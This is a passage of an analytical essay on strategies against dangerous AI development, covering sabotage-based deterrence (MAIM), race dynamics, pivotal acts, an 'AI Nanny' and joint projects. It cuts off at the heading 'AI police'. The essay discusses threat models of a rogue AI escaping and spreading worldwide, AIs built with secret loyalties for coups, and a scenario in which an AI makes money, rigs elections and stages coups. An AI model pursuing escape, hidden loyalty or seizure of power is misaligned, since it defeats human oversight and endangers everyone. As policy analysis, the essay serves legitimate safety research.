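### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a system of deterrence based on limited attacks. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can devastate the other even after being struck first.

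The argument for deterrence by sabotage starts from the power that superintelligence might give a state that alone had it. Such a state could develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and might even disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Rivals could not rely on its promises, so they would sabotage the project before it was complete. If every government expects this, none has much reason to bid for dominance.

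Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment, which means making an aggressor regret an attack even if it succeeds. MAIM mainly threatens denial, which means making the forbidden project fail. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis, who also worked on the draft treaty, notes that experts often consider denial the more stable of the two, provided that the threat is credible. He describes a ladder of escalation with four main steps:

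1. covert sabotage of the AI project
2. open cyberattacks
3. physical attacks, for instance with missiles or drones
4. wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI

If the attacker escalates gradually, a rival can back down after each step, and the attacker can see whether a mild measure was enough. Delaney writes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that physical attacks could target the energy supplies for frontier training as well as the computers. To keep the conflict limited, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to build data centres far from civilians, avoid making the centres much harder to attack, and discuss which activities would provoke a response.

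For the threat to work, states must be able to detect a dangerous project, damage it in time and understand one another's limits. Critics have challenged all three conditions, and Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja have answered some of the criticisms.

### Seeing the project

States can count chips and photograph data centres, but these measure AI progress only partly. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek built with much less money and infrastructure than American frontier models needed. Its release in January 2025 surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations. A rival's spies would have to track new algorithms as well as buildings, at a dozen or more laboratories in the United States alone. They would also have to detect any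 false information meant to make a project look less advanced than it was.

Arnold distinguishes two kinds of error. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence and attack. Or it might miss a new model design and fail to act in time. The first error could be common even with good spies, because real bids would be rare. Suppose a rival makes a secret bid in one year out of fifty. Its opponent's spies detect nine out of ten real bids, but raise a false alarm in one out of every twenty years without a bid. About 73% of the alarms would then be false.

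Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, agree that poor visibility makes war more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They think deterrence would give states a reason to accept inspections, which would reduce mistakes. Abecassis had already pointed out that this plan is circular, because a state would threaten sabotage to gain access to a rival's project but would need that access to know when to carry out the threat. He sees one way around this problem, threatening other targets until the rival grants access. That would be a form of blackmail with no obvious precedent, and governments would have good reason to resist it.

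### Damaging it in time

Frontier AI looks vulnerable to a capable state. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They also think a great power could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Security at most laboratories is weak. Protecting the data centres, chip supply and laboratories would take time and money away from the race.

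But the damage might not last. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a state could rebuild its data centres, move the training elsewhere or spread it over many sites. Abecassis adds that developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they could notice interference and return to an earlier copy. He cites an estimate that even Stuxnet affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If a similar attack disabled 11% of the chips in a training run and the rest carried on, a 100-day run would take 112 days.

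Abecassis has seen sabotage slow AI projects in tabletop exercises where people play the American and Chinese governments. Both sides often attacked each other's projects in secret, but he had not seen espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halt AI development. Games are weak evidence about real governments, and he says his sample is small, but they show how a threat of sabotage could turn into continuous sabotage without stopping the race.

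A delay may also be too small a penalty to deter anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who object that a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Suppose leaders value success at a hundred times the cost of the project, and attackers would destroy only the project. On average, the leaders would gain by continuing unless sabotage worked more than 99% of the time. A cautious government might give up even if sabotage were much less likely to work, as Abecassis acknowledges, because few leaders want to lose a huge investment or risk a wider conflict. But the more strongly leaders believed that superintelligence meant world dominance, the more tempted they would be to take the chance.

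In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful even if a state races anyway. The state would have to spend more on protection and less on research, and it would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. That is plausible, but it is a weaker claim than saying MAIM would prevent the state from racing. They describe the aim as holding off destabilising projects for some years, until states can agree on a system they can verify.

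In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM suggests that stealing a rival's model also counts as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two states. Theft would help preserve the balance of power, but if the model was dangerous in itself, it would do nothing for safety, because two states would then be running the model instead of one.

### Agreeing on the trigger

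Hendrycks and his co-authors would treat an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AIs develop the next generation without human researchers, as a clear reason to attack. This limit is more specific than a ban on "superintelligence", but AI research could become fully autonomous in many small steps. The use of AI to build its successors, which worried Amodei, has grown gradually, with no obvious day on which a rival would have had to act. A new model built for ordinary programming could also turn out to be good at AI research, and its developers could improve it further after training.

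Abecassis also fears that this trigger comes too late, citing the view that a recursion might proceed too quickly for foreign spies to identify it and their government to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They think that if this is wrong, the same inspections could support earlier limits with a wider margin of safety.

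They also argue that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have suggested that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a national blackout is obvious to both sides, while two governments could honestly disagree about whether a laboratory has automated its research.

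Abecassis would set the limit earlier, at things outsiders can see, such as advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. States could check such limits more easily and would have more time to act, though everyone would wait longer for some benefits of advanced AI. Yudkowsky called for a similar treaty in *TIME* in 2023, an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. In both proposals, force would support a rule that inspectors could apply without judging how intelligent a new model was.

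### Keeping the attack limited

Even if an attack could succeed, a government might not dare to launch it. Wildeford and Delaney note that the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders who wanted to disable an American AI project would have to weigh that risk, and might prefer to live with American dominance. The United States could also threaten massive retaliation for any sabotage while making its data centres harder to find and destroy. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM would be if countries had not clearly agreed on MAIM's limits.

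They also doubt that governments would accept the idea behind MAIM, because training an AI is a normal activity today and firing missiles at a data centre is not. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once security officials understand the stakes, since nuclear deterrence would have seemed absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. They cite American action against Iran's nuclear programme as a parallel, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with, whereas China and the United States both do.

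Wildeford and Delaney also object that AI attacks are hard to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't depend on knowing who attacked, because a project stops whether or not its owner can identify the saboteur. They are right about the immediate effect, but the victim might blame and attack the wrong country.

More than two states could take part in deterrence. An international body in charge of computing power, and each of its member states, could have the means to disable a dangerous project. This would make it harder for China and the United States to protect each other's violations, as the veto in the MIRI draft would let them do. But it would suffer from the unilateralist's curse, since the most alarmed member could act alone. If each state had a 3% chance of wrongly ordering an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one wrongful attack that year would be about 6%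 with two states and 26% with ten. Requiring several states to agree would make wrongful attacks less likely, but it would also slow the response and let a violator's friends block it.

### The Manhattan Trap

The danger of such attacks is also an argument against racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, examine the proposal that the United States should build superintelligence before China in a project like the one that produced the atomic bomb. They accept two assumptions behind the proposal and work out where these lead. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival.

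Under these assumptions, a state in the race would face three dangers. Its rivals would see the project as a threat to their existence and might attack it. If they didn't, the state might lose control of an AI stronger than any army. And if it kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones. An American victory could therefore end democracy in the United States, even if the aim was to defend it.

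Good security would not solve the first problem. If Chinese spies can steal the research, the United States gains no lasting lead, but if they cannot, China has more reason to attack. Strict security would probably also concentrate the project in fewer places, making it an easier target. Katzke and Futerman see three ways for the United States to avoid a serious risk of war. China might not understand what superintelligence means, but then the United States would have no rival to race against. The United States might keep the project secret, but this is unlikely at the necessary scale. Or China might be close enough to expect to win the race, but then the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

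Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. They illustrate this with the payoffs below, which are for one of the two states. In their original table, the payoffs for cases where one state holds back and the other doesn't fit this definition only if the second number in each pair belongs to the state in the row.

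| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If q is the chance that the rival holds back, the state can expect 10q from restraint and 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q from racing. Restraint is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. The two states would need only a little trust, but this result depends heavily on the value of racing alone, which is 2 here. If racing alone were worth 9, the state would need to put the chance of restraint above 50%. If it were worth more than 10, the state would race whatever it expected of its rival, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma.

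Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which racing is rational. The United States estimates a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers either outcome a disaster, so it races. Inspections that lowered the chance of China building one to 5% would reverse the decision. A large enough risk of war would also reverse it. If racing carried an additional 15% chance of a catastrophic war, its total risk would be 23.5%, which is higher than the 20% risk of not racing.

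The argument depends mostly on the assumption that superintelligence would provide a decisive military advantage. For that to happen, its abilities would have to grow very suddenly, and it would have to overcome nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene earlier. The sudden progress that gives countries a reason to race would also leave little time to develop methods of control, which is a reason to expect control to fail. If the assumption is wrong, the race is less dangerous, but the main reason for it is also gone. Wildeford and Delaney are among those who doubt the assumption, because China was only about six months behind in 2025 and might steal an American model or protect its nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a lead of months into a large gap in ability.

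The trust dilemma also depends on states caring mainly about survival. Katzke and Futerman say that both countries would prefer restraint if the chance of disaster were more than negligible. This is too strong for a government that values dominance for its own sake, which might accept a 5% risk of disaster. Abecassis doubts that either power would be content with possible inferiority, and Wildeford and Delaney think the United States may not want to give up a bid for dominance. Katzke and Futerman have shown that a purely defensive argument for racing undermines itself, but some leaders may have other motives.

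### When the AI is already loose

Force might also be a last resort against an AI that had already escaped. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), published by RAND, assumes that an AI is spreading around the world and will probably soon cause a catastrophe. Vermeer told Vox that he studied this case partly because people tend to "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

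Vermeer chose three options that might have worldwide reach and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. He used published research to ask what would have to be true for each to work. He did not run experiments or estimate probabilities. He left out local measures, such as cutting the power to a few data centres, so his findings do not rule out using them against an AI that has not spread.

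| Option | Why it might fail | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Buildings and modern designs protect electronics to an unknown degree | Massive damage to power and other infrastructure, with a risk of nuclear war |
| A global internet shutdown | The network has too many alternative connections, and a capable AI might find others | Severe disruption of essential services and the economy |
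| Specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI for computers or delete it | The tools are speculative, and the rogue AI might defeat them | Less direct damage, but people could lose control of the tools too |

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable defence. He finds the specialised AIs more promising, but the more freedom they had to fight, the harder they might be to control. The pulses could do more harm to humanity's efforts to survive than to the rogue AI, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for a first strike. An internet shutdown could contain the AI without destroying it, and people would then have to organise the rest of the fight offline. Combining the methods might work better than using one alone, but Vermeer thinks even this might not be enough.

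Vermeer therefore recommends planning with other countries before any crisis, so that they could respond jointly with more local measures. RAND has tried to prepare officials for this kind of decision. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played the American president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. But Vermeer's main lesson is that preventing such an emergency matters most, because nobody has a dependable way to end one.

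### How long force can hold back AI

Before an AI escapes, a successful attack could delay its development, though probably not for long. Suppose a strike destroys 90% of a state's AI chips and the state can't replace any of them. If training efficiency keeps tripling every year, after 2.1 years the remaining 10% could do as much as all the chips could before the strike. New chips would shorten the delay, while losing key researchers or slower progress would lengthen it. The attacker would have to strike again, and by then the target might have spread its chips among smaller, better hidden sites.

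Deterrence is most likely to work when the forbidden activity depends on facilities that are easy to see and slow to rebuild, such as chip factories or very large data centres. It is less likely to work against automated research, because a government may doubt that its rivals can detect the research or agree on when it has begun. It is even less dependable against a small group with no territory to defend, because other states may not know where to find the group.

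Lasting prevention would require states to keep finding new projects for as long as AI remained dangerous. Bombs cannot find projects, and spies alone would make mistakes, so states would need something like the registers and inspectors of the MIRI draft. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make itself better able to withstand hostile uses of AI, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. This could reduce the pressure to strike first, though it would not prevent anyone from building a dangerous system.

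Hendrycks and Khoja hope that the threat of sabotage would push rivals towards inspections. That could happen if governments negotiated before anyone attacked. A state that had just lost its data centres to a foreign strike would have much less reason to show the attacker where it was building the next ones.

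## Using one AI or one joint project to prevent all others

Some researchers propose that the first developer of a safe AGI use it to find and stop dangerous projects. Others want many governments to build and own that AI together.

### Four steps to dominance

A developer that wants to protect the world this way needs a lead over its rivals, a powerful and obedient AI, a way to use that AI to stop the other projects, and enough lasting control to keep new ones from starting. If each of these four requirements had a 70% chance of being met once the earlier ones were met, the whole plan would have a 24% chance of success.

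A developer's lead has to last longer than its safety work and its action against rivals combined. If it were 12 months ahead and spent eight months checking its AI and three months stopping other projects, it would have one month to spare. A spy who copied the model could wipe out the lead overnight. Turchin and colleagues discuss gathering the best researchers in one place, as the Manhattan Project did, to get further ahead and take more care. They note that the Manhattan Project's scientists studied whether a nuclear explosion could set off a chain reaction in the atmosphere, while later programmes were less careful. The Soviets exploded a bomb over their own troops, and Indian workers dropped explosives meant for India's first bomb. These anecdotes are weak evidence that the first project is usually the safest, especially since two Manhattan Project physicists died after accidents with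 the same plutonium core at Los Alamos.

The AI might not have to be a superintelligence. Turchin and colleagues think an AI that cannot improve itself could be enough if it were very good at designing weapons or planning strategy, particularly if a superpower controlled it. For instance, an AI that only calculated nuclear war scenarios might show its owner how to strike without suffering retaliation. Getting the AI to obey its owner is harder. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

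The AI could act proactively, by attacking rival projects before they finish, or reactively, by limiting the harm from AIs that others build. It might also gain power without a war, by earning money or by negotiating so well that everyone wants its services. But in a scenario from the physicist Max Tegmark, which Turchin and colleagues cite, an AI starts by making money and goes on to rig elections and stage coups. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* argues that if progress is slow, the first AGI will have to use ordinary methods, such as hacking into rival projects and then monitoring everyone. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not dare to try.

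To keep control, a single AI or project would have to stop future competitors as well as today's. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so ever smaller groups would become able to build a dangerous AI. According to Axios, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, Dean Ball, has described "self-sovereign" agents that could earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks, so some future threats may have no laboratory behind them. *Against Racing to AGI* questions whether the winner of a race could completely dominate the losers.

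### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky calls the third step a pivotal act, which he defines strictly as an action that will still make a large positive difference in a billion years. In practice, researchers use the term for an event that settles the outcome in humanity's favour or drastically improves the odds. Raising the chance of a good future from 50% to 51% would be very valuable but not pivotal. The strict definition is meant to stop people from calling any useful research pivotal. For example, a machine that proves theorems could help mathematicians contribute to alignment, but other AI projects would remain as dangerous as before.

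Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) argues that such an act is necessary. He expects five more developers to become able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If the leading developers all hold back, they only postpone the danger, unless hardware and software progress both stop everywhere. Building a weak, harmless AI would not stop the others either. He concludes that the first developers have to align an AI that can carry out one very large act.

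His usual example is using tiny machines to find and burn all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this. He chose it as a slight overestimate of the power required, partly because he thinks every real candidate is too extreme to discuss publicly.

Yudkowsky also argues that no pivotal act is weak enough to be safe. If people could stop all dangerous AI projects without an AI's help, they could do it now. An AI that could do it for them, against opponents about as capable as they are, would be too powerful to be harmless. He compares such an AI to a nuclear reactor core, which melts down unless its design actively prevents this. The developers also can't practise, because others would notice the first failed attempt to burn all GPUs. The AI's good behaviour in safe training would have to carry over to a dangerous task it had never performed.

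This leaves out tasks that people could do slowly and an AI could speed up. Inspectors under the MIRI draft treaty, for example, would benefit from tamper-resistant chips that may take two to five years to develop. An AI that designed them in one year would help without seizing anything. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that the chips wouldn't stop anyone until governments required them, so such an AI would be pivotal only in combination with political action.

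### What counts as a safe AGI

Nate Soares, also of MIRI, calls an AGI safe if deploying it has at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also requires the AGI to be powerful enough to end the period of danger from other AIs, which makes his standard stricter than it sounds. People can already build harmless AIs, so he thinks the hard part is building one that is both safe and that powerful.

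Soares thinks a team that got this far would have solved most of the alignment problem and could easily reduce the risk much further. He compares this to a circuit that gives the right answer 51% of the time. An engineer who ran it 10,001 times and took the majority answer would be right about 98% of the time. The comparison works only if the errors are independent. A single hidden flaw in an AGI's goals would affect every copy, and if it killed everyone, the team could not try again. Soares may still be right that the methods needed to reach 50% would take a team well beyond it, but the comparison doesn't show this.

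One critic of Soares argued that safety is a continuing process with many layers, including monitoring and careful deployment, rather than the work of one system. The critic expected governments and large companies to have stronger AIs than private individuals, and to be able to contain a dangerous AI by denying it resources. A defender of pivotal acts replied that people might one day train a world-ending AI on a home computer, and asked what would prevent that. The critic's approach depends on defence keeping up with attack, while Soares's depends on one team getting everything right before people can train such an AI at home.

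### Critch's case against planning one

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agrees that somebody must prevent unsafe AGI, but disagrees that an AGI developer should plan to do it by force. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), he considers an organisation that intends to shut down its rivals by hacking them, destroying their hardware with small robots, flooding the media with campaigns against them, or threatening them. He argues that such an intention does harm long before anyone acts on it.

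An organisation planning to prevent all other AGI projects would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as opponents. Other institutions would not want to work with it, and as it grew, its staff would begin to distrust one another. Once it had a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could respond, even if this was rash. Former employees would tell other developers about the plan, and those developers would then fear for their property and safety and race harder.

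Critch also finds a gap in the usual argument for pivotal acts. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one safe AGI is not enough if the world lets unsafe projects continue, but he argues that it doesn't follow that the first safe AGI must destroy the others. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger and who could then help regulate AI. Critch would even like humanity to have devices that can disable the hardware behind a runaway AI in an emergency, but he objects to AGI developers planning to build and use them.

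Critics answered that demonstrations don't reliably lead to bans. Governments have not jointly banned gain-of-function research, in which scientists study viruses by making them more dangerous, although everyone understands what a plague is and far less money depends on this research than on AI. One critic also thought a single organisation was orders of magnitude more likely to carry out a pivotal act than the major governments were to carry one out together, even after allowing for the harm Critch describes. Critch replied that people who consider only the act keep ignoring the preparation it requires. Neither side gave evidence for the size of these effects.

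A rough formula helps explain why they disagree. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is D if nobody plans a pivotal act, and planning one adds h by causing fear and racing. If a successful act removes the danger completely, planning one reduces the overall risk only if its chance of success is above h/(D + h). If h is ten percentage points, the act needs a 33% chance of success when D is 20%, a 17% chance when D is 50%, and a 10% chance when D is 90%. People who expect disaster anyway will therefore accept a plan that is much less likely to succeed.

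A compromise would be to discourage anyone from founding a company for this purpose, but let a responsible team act if it ended up with a sufficiently powerful AI. That team would have to compare the risk of acting at once with the risk of waiting. Suppose acting now carries a 30% risk of catastrophe because the AI may be misaligned, and six more months of work would halve that risk. Waiting lowers the total risk to 22% if a rival has an 8% chance of causing a catastrophe in the meantime, but raises it to 32% if the rival's chance is 20%. If several teams did this calculation with different guesses, the most confident one would act first.

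### Spreading the change over many institutions

Critch's second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), proposes a way to make a similarly large change without a single powerful actor. He defines a pivotal outcome as a result that moves humanity onto a safer path, and a pivotal process as one in which many institutions each contribute part of that result. His example is an "AI immune system" that combines a far more secure internet with a network of non-nuclear devices that use electromagnetic pulses to disable any hardware that seems to be running a rogue AI. One company might design the devices, and different states could install them on their own territory.

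He thinks this would be safer because the world would not change all at once, and easier because nobody would seem to be planning a takeover. He admits that the institutions would have to solve many coordination problems and might not succeed.

Yudkowsky replied beneath the essay that the idea sounds less frightening mainly because it is vague. He asked who would run the pulse devices, how they would watch every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. Other readers pointed out that software able to recognise a rogue AI would have to be complicated, so a clever AI could probably hack it. False alarms would also be a problem, since a network that checked 100,000 sites a day and made one mistake per million checks would wrongly disable a site about every ten days.

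These questions count against the example more than against shared action in general. If each state controlled the devices on its own territory, no foreign company could switch off that state's computers, but the state could also protect its own dangerous project. Critch welcomed a commenter's suggestion on his first essay that any realistic plan needs both technical and political ability, and that a plan with less of one needs more of the other. This would explain why Yudkowsky, who expects little from governments, needs such a powerful AI.

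### How much time the act would buy

If someone burned all the world's GPUs, governments would treat the people responsible as enemies, have factories make more chips, and probably race harder than before. One critic of pivotal acts concluded that a lasting one would require the developer's AI to defeat every army and then govern the world, or at least persuade existing governments to accept its plans. Aligning an AI for that might be no easier than aligning a superintelligence in general, although a pivotal act was supposed to require only something more limited. A defender admitted that destroying the chips would be pivotal only if something also prevented new ones. He suggested machines that are hard to eradicate and only destroy GPUs, but people might evade them by building a different kind of chip.

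Even permanently stopping all rival projects might not give people much time. They would still have to decide what goals to give a later, much more powerful AI, and people inside the winning project or its supporters could press them to hurry. In one thought experiment, the UN Security Council authorises an AI that permanently shuts down all competitors. People must then choose quickly among several sets of goals, all but one of which would turn out well. If they choose the flawed one, humanity dies out gradually and contentedly over a few dozen generations.

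An act that buys little time could still be pivotal, though some people would disagree. One of the original examples of a pivotal act is an AI that copies 50 human researchers into computers and runs them 10,000 times faster than normal. This wouldn't make the world safe by itself, since the researchers would still have to solve alignment. But each would experience about 833 years of thinking in a single month, so the act could be worthwhile even if it bought very little calendar time.

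### The AI Nanny

Goertzel's AI Nanny would keep order for a long period instead of performing one decisive act. It would control the world while people worked out how to create a superintelligence that would probably be good for them. Turchin and colleagues list four properties that he thought it should have:

- general intelligence somewhat above the human level
- connections to powerful surveillance systems around the world
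- control of a massive number of robots
- a design with an explicit set of goals

Surveillance would let the Nanny find forbidden projects, and the robots would let it stop them. The limit on its intelligence is supposed to keep it manageable. Turchin and colleagues then describe four levels at which people could put the idea into practice:

1. A surveillance network with little intelligence of its own enforces a worldwide ban on self-improving AI.
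2. A large international project builds an AI whose ability comes from stored knowledge rather than flexible thinking. Alternatively, a human upload running at high speed governs the world as an "AI king".
3. A network of narrow AIs acts as a police force against self-improving AIs and other dangers.
4. A superintelligence as far above people as people are above apes keeps order.

They attribute the fourth level to Goertzel, but an AI at that level would be much more intelligent than the one he describes in their quote, which is "somewhat above the human level". The difference matters because Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon argued that making a Nanny safe would require solving almost all the safety problems of a self-improving AI. The Nanny would need good goals, would have to interpret them correctly in new situations, and could not be allowed to change them. If developers could do all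 this, they could perhaps build the final superintelligence straight away.

Turchin and colleagues agree with the objection at the fourth level, but reply that a weaker system might be intelligent enough to control AI research without being too intelligent for people to control. This works only if such a middle range exists. The minimum ability needed to police AI rises as dangerous systems become cheaper to build and easier to hide, though a Nanny that also restricted AI research could slow that rise. The maximum ability that people can control rises with progress in alignment.

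Their suggestions for keeping the Nanny limited are no longer convincing. They thought opaque neural networks would prevent it from improving itself, and its enormous size would stop it from leaking onto the internet. But developers already use opaque networks to help build better ones, and even a very large model is easy to copy. Opacity also makes it harder for people to find a mistake in the Nanny's goals.

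The Nanny would also need to gain power. Turchin and colleagues think that this, like a ban, might require a world government, perhaps created after a frightening accident. They consider a scenario in which most of the world unites peacefully and then forces the remaining "rogue states" to join. The first level is little more than a ban with automated inspectors, so it would face the same political obstacles as the MIRI draft.

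### Building it together

An international project could remove one reason to fear the first powerful AI, because no single country or company would own it. The psychologist Gary Marcus has suggested an AI equivalent of CERN, the physics laboratory that European governments fund together. Turchin and colleagues think such a project could build an AI Nanny under international control. They liken the idea to the Baruch Plan of 1946, a US proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. Turchin and colleagues feared in 2019 that the chance for an AI CERN might already be gone, because many companies had their own projects and there was plenty of hardware and published research available.

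A joint project doesn't by itself stop others from developing AGI elsewhere. Under the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, only the joint project could develop advanced AI, and its members would ban all other such work. The plan therefore combines a local solution with a treaty, and it needs the same inspectors as any other treaty. Its advantage over a plain ban is that members would share whatever benefits the project produced. But members would also learn how to build AGI, and could use that knowledge if they left.

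A single country could centralise AGI development too. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers what the US government should do if it took control of all American work on AGI. Drawing on interviews with experts, she recommends seven safety features without saying whether centralisation is a good idea:

- Technical staff report dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, after each large increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a set list.
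- Any worried staff member can trigger a short halt, while longer pauses need more senior approval.
- A civilian board of technical experts has legal power to block new training runs and risky internal uses.
- One team audits the safety work, and a separate team estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage.
- A geopolitics division follows other countries' progress and plans for crises such as theft, military threats or an attempt to seize power inside the project.
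- A national laboratory develops ways to verify international agreements on AI.
- The board sets limits on how far AIs may speed up the research.

For urgent reports, she suggests a channel like the one American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 to warn the president of threats. In its first year, the 1959 channel cut the delivery time for such messages from nine and a half hours to less than one. The pause rules and the board would also prevent some mistakes that competing companies might make. However, these features mostly protect the world from the American project, not from foreign ones.

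Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan from the start how it would use a decisive advantage. The plan should be non-violent, respect adversaries' sovereignty and not provoke retaliation. She warns that this may be impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy first. These conditions seem hard to combine with dominance, because a sovereign state can choose to build an AGI. To prevent that, the United States would still have to negotiate an agreement.

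Critch and David Krueger hope people will develop AI systems whose main purpose is to protect human survival. They expect many different groups to demand a say in governing any AI that could endanger everyone, so oversight by a single owner is unlikely to be satisfactory. Shared oversight could reduce the incentive to race and prevent one group's unusual views on acceptable risk from deciding the matter. They offer this only as a direction for research.

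Each route deals differently with people who don't take part.

| Route | How it deals with outsiders | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's pivotal act | Destroys their projects or forces them to stop | They may attack first or rebuild afterwards |
| AI Nanny | Watches everyone and stops forbidden work | Someone has to give it power over unwilling states |
| AI CERN or consortium | Invites them to join, and may ban other projects among members | States that refuse to join can continue |
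| Centralised American project | Controls work at home, and relies on intelligence and diplomacy abroad | Foreign states keep the power to build AGI |
| Safety system with shared oversight | Gives more groups a say, so that fewer want to stay outside | A group that still refuses has to be stopped by some other means |

### Provoking an attack

Racing for superintelligence risks provoking a pre-emptive attack, and so does a project meant to protect everyone. Turchin and colleagues note that if an AI in the United States shut down an AI in China, this could be an act of war, and that China might use nuclear weapons to prevent it. They compare the project to the doomsday machine imagined by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, a bomb able to kill everyone. Such a machine would be so provocative that building it could be worse than a nuclear attack. Merely intending to carry out the project could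 attract foreign and domestic secret services. Safety research could also become harder to publish if governments came to regard a method for aligning a world-dominating AI as part of a weapon.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would make attacks on rivals' AI projects a deliberate policy, so a developer could not count on finishing without interference. An international project is less threatening to its members, but an excluded great power might see a joint project by its rivals as worse than a purely American one. Including both China and the United States would therefore matter more than having many members.

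### One mistake for everyone

A dominant AI replaces many separate risks with one. If a hundred projects each had an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe, humanity would have about a 13% chance of survival. A dominant AI that stopped them all in time would improve those odds even if it had a 50% chance of destroying humanity. With only five such projects, it would be worthwhile only if its own risk were below about 10%. The case for dominance therefore depends on how many other dangerous projects would exist and how risky they would be.

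People might also be unable to correct a mistake. Critch and Krueger call an AI "prepotent" if it would change the world at least as much as humanity has and people couldn't stop it even if they all agreed to. An AI that no rival could resist might well be prepotent, since its defenses against hostile states would also work against its owners. The weaker AI Nanny avoids this only if people keep a reliable way to switch it off, and an enemy could try to use the same switch.

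### Who controls the AI

Even a perfectly obedient AI would give immense power to the people it obeys. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize control of a country. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AIs loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into AIs that other institutions later adopt. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone else. In the past, a coup needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom could refuse, but AI could remove much of that protection.

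Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend making AIs refuse to help with coups, letting outsiders check them for hidden loyalties and giving several institutions access to the strongest capabilities. The first two would suit a centralised project, but the third conflicts with any plan to protect the world by keeping one group far ahead of everyone else. Hastings-Woodhouse largely leaves the concentration of power out of her study, but she limits her proposed board to judging whether systems are technically safe, while other officials would decide how to use those systems against adversaries. This stops the board from becoming too powerful, though it doesn't restrain a president who controls those officials.

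A joint project could require several governments to approve each important use of the AI. If seven governments shared control and any five could authorise an action, no single leader could use the AI to take over the world, and two absent or hostile members could not block an emergency response. Five governments could still act against the other two, or against their own citizens. Requiring all seven to agree would protect the minority better, but it would let any member stop the AI from acting against that member's secret project.

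## Relying on many AIs to keep a dangerous one in check

If no single AI or project comes to dominate, many powerful AIs will coexist, with different owners and goals. Turchin and colleagues suggest that these AIs could protect people from any one of them that turned dangerous. This "net of AIs" would not require a world ruler or a ban on research, but the defending AIs would have to find and stop an attacker before it did too much harm.

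### AI police

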